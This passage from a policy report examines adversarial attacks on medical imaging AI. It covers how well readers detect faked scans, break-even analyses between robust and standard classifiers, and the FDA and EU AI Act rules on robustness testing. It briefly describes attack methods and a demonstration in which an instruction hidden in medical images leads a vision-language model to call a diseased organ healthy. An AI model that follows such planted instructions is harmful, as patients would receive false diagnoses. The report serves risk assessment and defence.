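The best reader before the training had seven years of experience, and the most experienced reader spotted the fewest fakes. After the training, the average share of fakes that readers recognised rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images they recognised fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues still see promise in the training.

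In practice, such a check would produce far more false alarms than detections. Among 10,000 mammograms with one fake, readers as accurate as the study's average before training would mistake about 1,700 real images for fakes and would miss the fake more than half the time. They might do better in a clinic, where they could compare an image with the patient's history and earlier scans. Readers in the study saw single images and were not asked for a diagnosis.

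Zhou and colleagues think experts could easily catch invisible attacks, because the classifier's answer would not match what the image plainly shows. This is reasonable if someone reads the image independently, but less reassuring for the borderline cases that Finlayson and Kohane expect a careful attacker to choose.

### Confirmed attacks up to late 2026

A short search of news and web sources found no confirmed adversarial attack on an imaging AI in clinical use, and no confirmed case of someone altering a patient's scan to cause a wrong diagnosis.

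AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an anonymous web page, describes a 2026 attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS hospital trust. It does not name the trust or supplier, and a search found no confirmation from a hospital, regulator or news outlet. It should not count as evidence unless someone confirms the attack.

Ordinary attacks on hospital computers are common. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. In the same article, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically.

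*Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) describes how one phishing email in 2021 led to the shutdown of computer systems across Ireland's health service. Recovery took months. In November 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported a recall of widely used image archive software over a critical security flaw. Criminals can therefore get the kind of access that image tampering requires, but the known cases involve locking or stealing data.

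In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Behrends quotes Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, on a possible new form of ransom. Cuocolo imagines an attacker corrupting a small share of a hospital's files, then selling a list of the files that are still genuine. Mirsky and colleagues described much the same scheme in 2019. It would work whether or not the hospital uses AI.

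Behrends also reports a demonstration in which researchers hid a written instruction inside medical images, telling a vision-language model to say that the organ looked healthy. This attack requires no gradients and little technical skill.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A change of 4/255 is hard to see, and without a signed original there is nothing to compare the image with. The resulting wrong answer looks like an ordinary software error.

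### Whether ordinary failures do more harm

Finlayson asks in his FAQ whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and answers "Nowhere close!" He worries first about dataset shift, where the patients or equipment differ from those in the training data. He also lists models that learn the wrong signals, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis. He doubts that many people want to hurt patients by hacking diagnoses, since few seemed motivated to hack pacemakers even though it had been possible for more than a decade.

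Shift may matter more than attacks because it can cause many missed diagnoses without anyone intending harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a new scanner lowers a classifier's detection rate from 90% to 80%. The classifier then misses 100 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. To do as much harm, an attacker who can hide the disease completely would have to alter the images of about 111 of those patients.

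Finlayson replies that hospitals should still consider the risk. For each system, a hospital can ask whether the person who submits the data gains from a particular answer. Often nobody does, and the hospital doesn't need to look further. But the senior people he spoke to at hospitals and insurers who were investing in machine learning had generally not heard of adversarial examples.

He also argues that adversarial examples show a model has not learned which changes are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and that this is a reason to distrust it even without an attacker. The evidence for this is mixed. Adversarial training improved accuracy on most corrupted MedMNIST datasets, but training on ordinary image faults may give much of the same benefit more efficiently.

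An attacker can also choose the victim. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone adding signs of cancer to a political candidate's scan, leading the candidate to withdraw from an election. One false scan would not noticeably change a hospital's average accuracy, so monitoring that might detect a faulty scanner would miss it.

### When a robust model detects more disease

The break-even formula from the first section also applies if we count only missed disease. Suppose, with invented rates, that a standard model detects 90% of disease on unaltered images and none on attacked ones, while a robust model detects 84% and 70%, respectively. The robust model detects more disease overall only if attackers alter the images of more than 6 / (6 + 70) = 7.9% of diseased patients. The table shows how many of 1,000 diseased patients each model would detect.

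| Share attacked | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 840 |
| 1% | 891 | 839 |
| 5% | 855 | 833 |
| 8% | 828 | 829 |
| 20% | 720 | 812 |

If attackers reach 1% of these patients, choosing the robust model means missing 52 more of them. The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Changed assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| The robust model detects 88% on unaltered images instead of 84% | 2.8% |
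| A stronger attack cuts the robust model's detection to 40% instead of 70% | 13% |
| The attacker has only a substitute model, so the standard model still detects 45% under attack | 19% |

A weak evaluation can therefore mislead a buyer. If a paper reports 70% accuracy under PGD but an adaptive attack would have reduced it to 40%, a hospital where attackers alter the images of 10% of diseased patients would choose the wrong model.

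How many images an attacker must alter depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. An attacker who cannot tell who is ill would have to alter about 790 images to reach 7.9% of the diseased patients. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could run it first and skip every image it already classifies as healthy.

Counting false alarms usually raises the break-even share. Suppose the standard model wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people and the robust model wrongly flags 14%, or 396 more people. If missing one case is as bad as 100 false alarms, the extra false alarms equal about four missed cases, and the break-even share rises from 7.9% to 13%. If a missed case is only as bad as 20 false alarms, it rises to 34%.

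A dishonest dermatologist would alter images in the other direction, to make healthy patients look ill. Suppose this makes the standard model flag every altered image and the robust model flag only 30% of them. The robust model then gives fewer false alarms if the attacker alters more than 4 / (4 + 70) = 5.4% of healthy people's images.

Now add a clinician who reads every image without relying on the classifier. The cases that the classifier misses without an attack are often faint, so let the clinician catch half of them. A small perturbation leaves the signs of disease visible, so let the clinician catch 90% of the cases that the classifier misses only because of the attack. Together they detect:

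| | Standard model and clinician | Robust model and clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95% | 92% |
| Attacked images | 86% | 90.6% |

The break-even share is now 3 / (3 + 4.6) = 39%, because the clinician catches most of the attacked cases and leaves fewer for the robust model to catch. If the attacker chooses only faint cases, so that the clinician catches half of these too, the share falls back to 7.9%. It is also 7.9% if the clinician looks only at images the classifier has flagged, because then nobody sees the cases it missed. For a clinician who tends to accept the classifier's answer, the share would be between 7.9% and 39%.

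Some wrong answers do very little harm. NHS England's pilot first runs AI products in shadow mode, where their output does not guide care. Other software only changes the order in which radiologists read images. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, in which moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. If a correct flag saves little time, losing it to an attack probably does little harm, provided a radiologist still reads every X-ray promptly.

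If the attacker instead removes the tumour from the scan, both models detect almost nothing, and the clinician sees the same false image. Radiologists in the CT experiment missed 90% of removed cancers. Against this attack, the robust model has no benefit to offset its lower clean accuracy, whatever the attack rate.

Protecting the images can also change which model is better. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from the image, when it is captured, so that investigators can later tell whether anyone changed the image. If attackers target the images of 10% of diseased patients, and checking hashes or signatures before each reading stops nine attacks in ten, the share falls to 1%. In the first example, the standard model is then again the better choice. These checks do not lower accuracy on unaltered images, but they cannot detect a patch on the lens or a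 carefully chosen camera angle.

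## What medical device rules ask of manufacturers

Software that diagnoses disease from images counts as a medical device in the United States and the European Union, so its maker usually has to submit evidence before selling it. Regulators in both places now name adversarial inputs as a risk, but neither the US guidance on security testing nor the EU's AI Act prescribes an attack to test against, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy.

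### US guidance on device security

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most imaging AI through a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives its advice on security in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, a final guidance dated February 3, 2026. It replaced a version from June 2025, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the changes included aligning it with a new quality-management rule.

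Unlike the guidance, section 524B of the US device law is binding. It applies to any "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA includes devices that can connect even if their manufacturers never meant them to go online, so an image classifier on a hospital network would almost certainly qualify. Manufacturers of cyber devices must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, and processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

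The FDA recommends that a device verify that nobody has altered incoming data in transit or in storage. It also recommends that the device check that data from outside sources have the expected format and, where appropriate, fall within safe limits. Only the first check would reveal an adversarial perturbation, because a pixel that an attacker has changed from 0.500 to 0.516 still passes any check of format or range.

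The integrity check has to be cryptographic. The FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, which are codes for catching accidental errors, because an attacker can change the image and recompute the code. It also notes that cryptography can't show that data are valid, so a signature would not reveal a patch on the lens.

The FDA lists robustness, fuzz and penetration tests, among others. Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to find failures. It is better at finding crashes than adversarial examples, because random changes almost never flip a diagnosis that a single FGSM step can reverse, as the linear X-ray classifier showed.

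In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the product. They could run PGD or AutoAttack, but the FDA's section on testing doesn't mention adversarial examples, so the testers might examine only passwords and network connections.

Some of the FDA's general reasoning applies well to image classifiers. The agency points out that a software fault may be acceptable if it appears only sporadically, but not if an attacker can trigger it continuously. Carlini and colleagues argued for worst-case testing on much the same grounds. The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe how a connected device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. Adding a universal perturbation to every scan on its way to the classifier would be one such attack.

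### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists "model evasion" among AI security risks. In this kind of attack, attackers craft or modify inputs so that a model classifies them incorrectly. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks on inputs. It also says that adversarial training may reduce accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage this trade-off.

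The minimum tests in the draft are again fuzz testing and penetration testing. The maker has to explain why its tests suit the model's risks, so a reviewer could ask about gradient attacks. But a maker could also report adversarial training without showing that it worked. The skin lesion networks that failed under two of AutoAttack's four attacks had all been adversarially trained.

This document was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed its completion as a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. A news search in November found no final version.

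The draft may already affect reviews. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some that don't connect to the internet. Its examples are about managing data, poisoned training data and access to personal information, so they don't show that reviewers routinely ask for adversarial tests.

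### The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to manage information security and protect software against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples. Under the MDR, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

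Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 leave manufacturers considerable choice. A manufacturer could argue that digitally signed images and a radiologist who reads every scan control the risk well enough without adversarial training. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets none itself. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested. Hospitals could therefore see a robustness figure for each device, but manufacturers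 might have measured it in different ways.

The two laws apply in parallel. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both in one technical file, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated July 8, 2026, postponed them. The new date depends on why a system is high-risk:

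| Route into the high-risk category | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A product covered by the laws in Annex I, Section A, which include the MDR | Software that detects tumours in CT scans | August 2, 2028 |
| A use listed in Annex III | Software that triages emergency patients | December 2, 2027 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to ordinary diagnostic imaging devices from August 2, 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes this as a one-year delay from August 2, 2027, since products under Annex I already had a year beyond the Act's general starting date of August 2026. The industry body MedTech Europe gives that general date as the original deadline. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III, so their makers should plan for the earlier Annex III date.

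In March 2026, the European Parliament supported a larger change: moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements would have reached them only through device law. The final text did not include this change. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, machinery did get an exemption from direct application of the Act.

### Whether any standard sets a value of ε

EU law presumes that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirement that the standard covers. A specific attack test could therefore come from a standard instead of the Act. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) says a key reason for the delay is that many such standards are missing. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards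 are ready.

The closest US document is *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), a consensus report from AAMI, a medical technology association. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it describes 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion, and gives advice on modelling them. Arnett reports that the FDA added the report to its list of recognised standards in February 2026. Manufacturers can cite recognised standards in a submission but don't have to use them. Neither AAMI's summary of the report's scope nor the Hogan Lovells account mentions an attack that a device must withstand.

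Part 2 of ISO's *Medical devices* guidance on risk management covers information security and the testing of trained models. It explains how to apply the existing standard, ISO 14971, and doesn't change its requirements.

Without an agreed test, a company can choose the attack and perturbation size behind its robustness figure. Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored much higher at a perturbation size of 1/255 than at 8/255, and a company could report either number for the same network. It could report an even higher number by using a weaker attack.

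### What a MedMNIST paper leaves out

Attack results are a small part of what a regulator needs. The table compares the evidence the FDA recommends in its draft AI guidance with what a typical MedMNIST robustness paper contains.

| Topic | Evidence the FDA recommends | Typical MedMNIST paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Performance in the intended patients, for a stated clinical purpose | Accuracy at choosing among fixed labels |
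| Test data | Independent data that the developers have not seen | A public test set that many developers have used |
| Sites and equipment | Results for each clinical site and type of equipment | One overall result |
| Patient groups | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and features of the disease | Overall accuracy, sometimes accuracy by class |
| Human users | For diagnostic aids, usually a study of readers with and without the software | The network alone |
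| Success | Clinically justified criteria and a sample size, both fixed in advance | A higher score than other methods |
| Attacks | Fuzz tests, penetration tests and an account of the defences | Accuracy under a named attack and budget |
| After release | A monitoring plan, where one is needed to control risk | Nothing |

More experiments on MedMNIST would not fill most of these gaps, because its files contain images and labels but not the patients' age or sex, the hospital or the scanner. Some of the original collections record such details, so researchers could recover them from there.

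The test sets are also small for this purpose. Suppose a skin classifier detects 90% of melanomas, and its maker wants to measure this rate to within 5 percentage points for men and women separately. The maker needs about 138 melanomas from each group, or 276 in all, but DermaMNIST's test set has only 223. The FDA doesn't expect this precision for every group unless the maker claims a specific level of performance for that group, but it wants enough patients in each group for the results to be meaningful.

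The FDA's emphasis on readers also matters for attack tests. If a radiologist uses the software as an aid, the useful measure is how often the two together miss disease in perturbed images, but robust accuracy measures only the software. A reader study could include some perturbed images to measure how many of the classifier's errors the radiologist catches. That number was the most uncertain assumption in the previous section's break-even calculations.

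Monitoring after release can detect changes in patients, equipment and users that a test before sale could miss. The FDA suggests watching for shifts in the input data and for corrupted, missing or duplicated records. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that type of device do.

Makers may also retrain a model after release. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for changes that a maker and the agency agree on in advance. A maker that relies on an attack test or a certificate should repeat it for each retrained model.

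### What public summaries can show

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. A 510(k) summary has to explain the basis for finding the device equivalent to an older one, and in its draft guidance on AI, the FDA recommends including details of the model and its validation. These summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Security evidence goes in a separate part of the submission.

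A manufacturer may have run adversarial tests even if its summary doesn't report any. Counting the summaries that mention such tests would show how many companies publish their results, but not how many devices have been tested or how well they did. To find out, a hospital has to ask the supplier which attack it used, with what budget, and how accurate the device was on clean and altered images.

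The FDA could require such a test for one type of device through "special controls", which are binding requirements for a device category. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports a new order that sets special controls for software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras. These controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

### Whether regulators should require attack tests

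A basic robustness test would take a manufacturer little work, since it already has the weights and test images, and AutoAttack takes only minutes on a small test set. The test also finds errors that fuzzing with random noise would almost never find. If every manufacturer had to report the result in the same form, hospitals could compare products and estimate whether a robust model was worth its lower clean accuracy.

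It's less clear what a regulator should do with the result. Nearly all undefended classifiers fail at common perturbation budgets, so a pass mark would in practice require a defence such as adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on clean images. While attacks remain rare or absent, a pass mark could therefore cause more missed disease than it prevents.

A single ε would also mean different things for different devices, as it does for different CT windows. A regulator would have to set ε for each task, ideally by asking clinicians how large a change can be before it alters the diagnosis.

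Companies would also design their products to pass the test. A defence that masks its gradients could pass a fixed attack, and so could a program that gives every image the same label, if the pass mark were low enough. Carlini and colleagues advise attacking the complete defence, but this requires skilled people who want to break it, which is harder to write into a standard than a list of four attacks. The FDA already asks manufacturers to report the expertise and independence of their penetration testers, and could ask the same about the people who test a classifier's robustness.

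Requiring manufacturers to report attack test results is therefore easier to justify than setting a pass mark. The FDA expects security work to increase with a device's risk, and attack testing could too. These tests matter most where the person who submits the image gains from a particular result, or where no clinician reads the image independently. For software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist, the same effort would probably be better spent on digitally signing images and testing on blurred or noisy scans.
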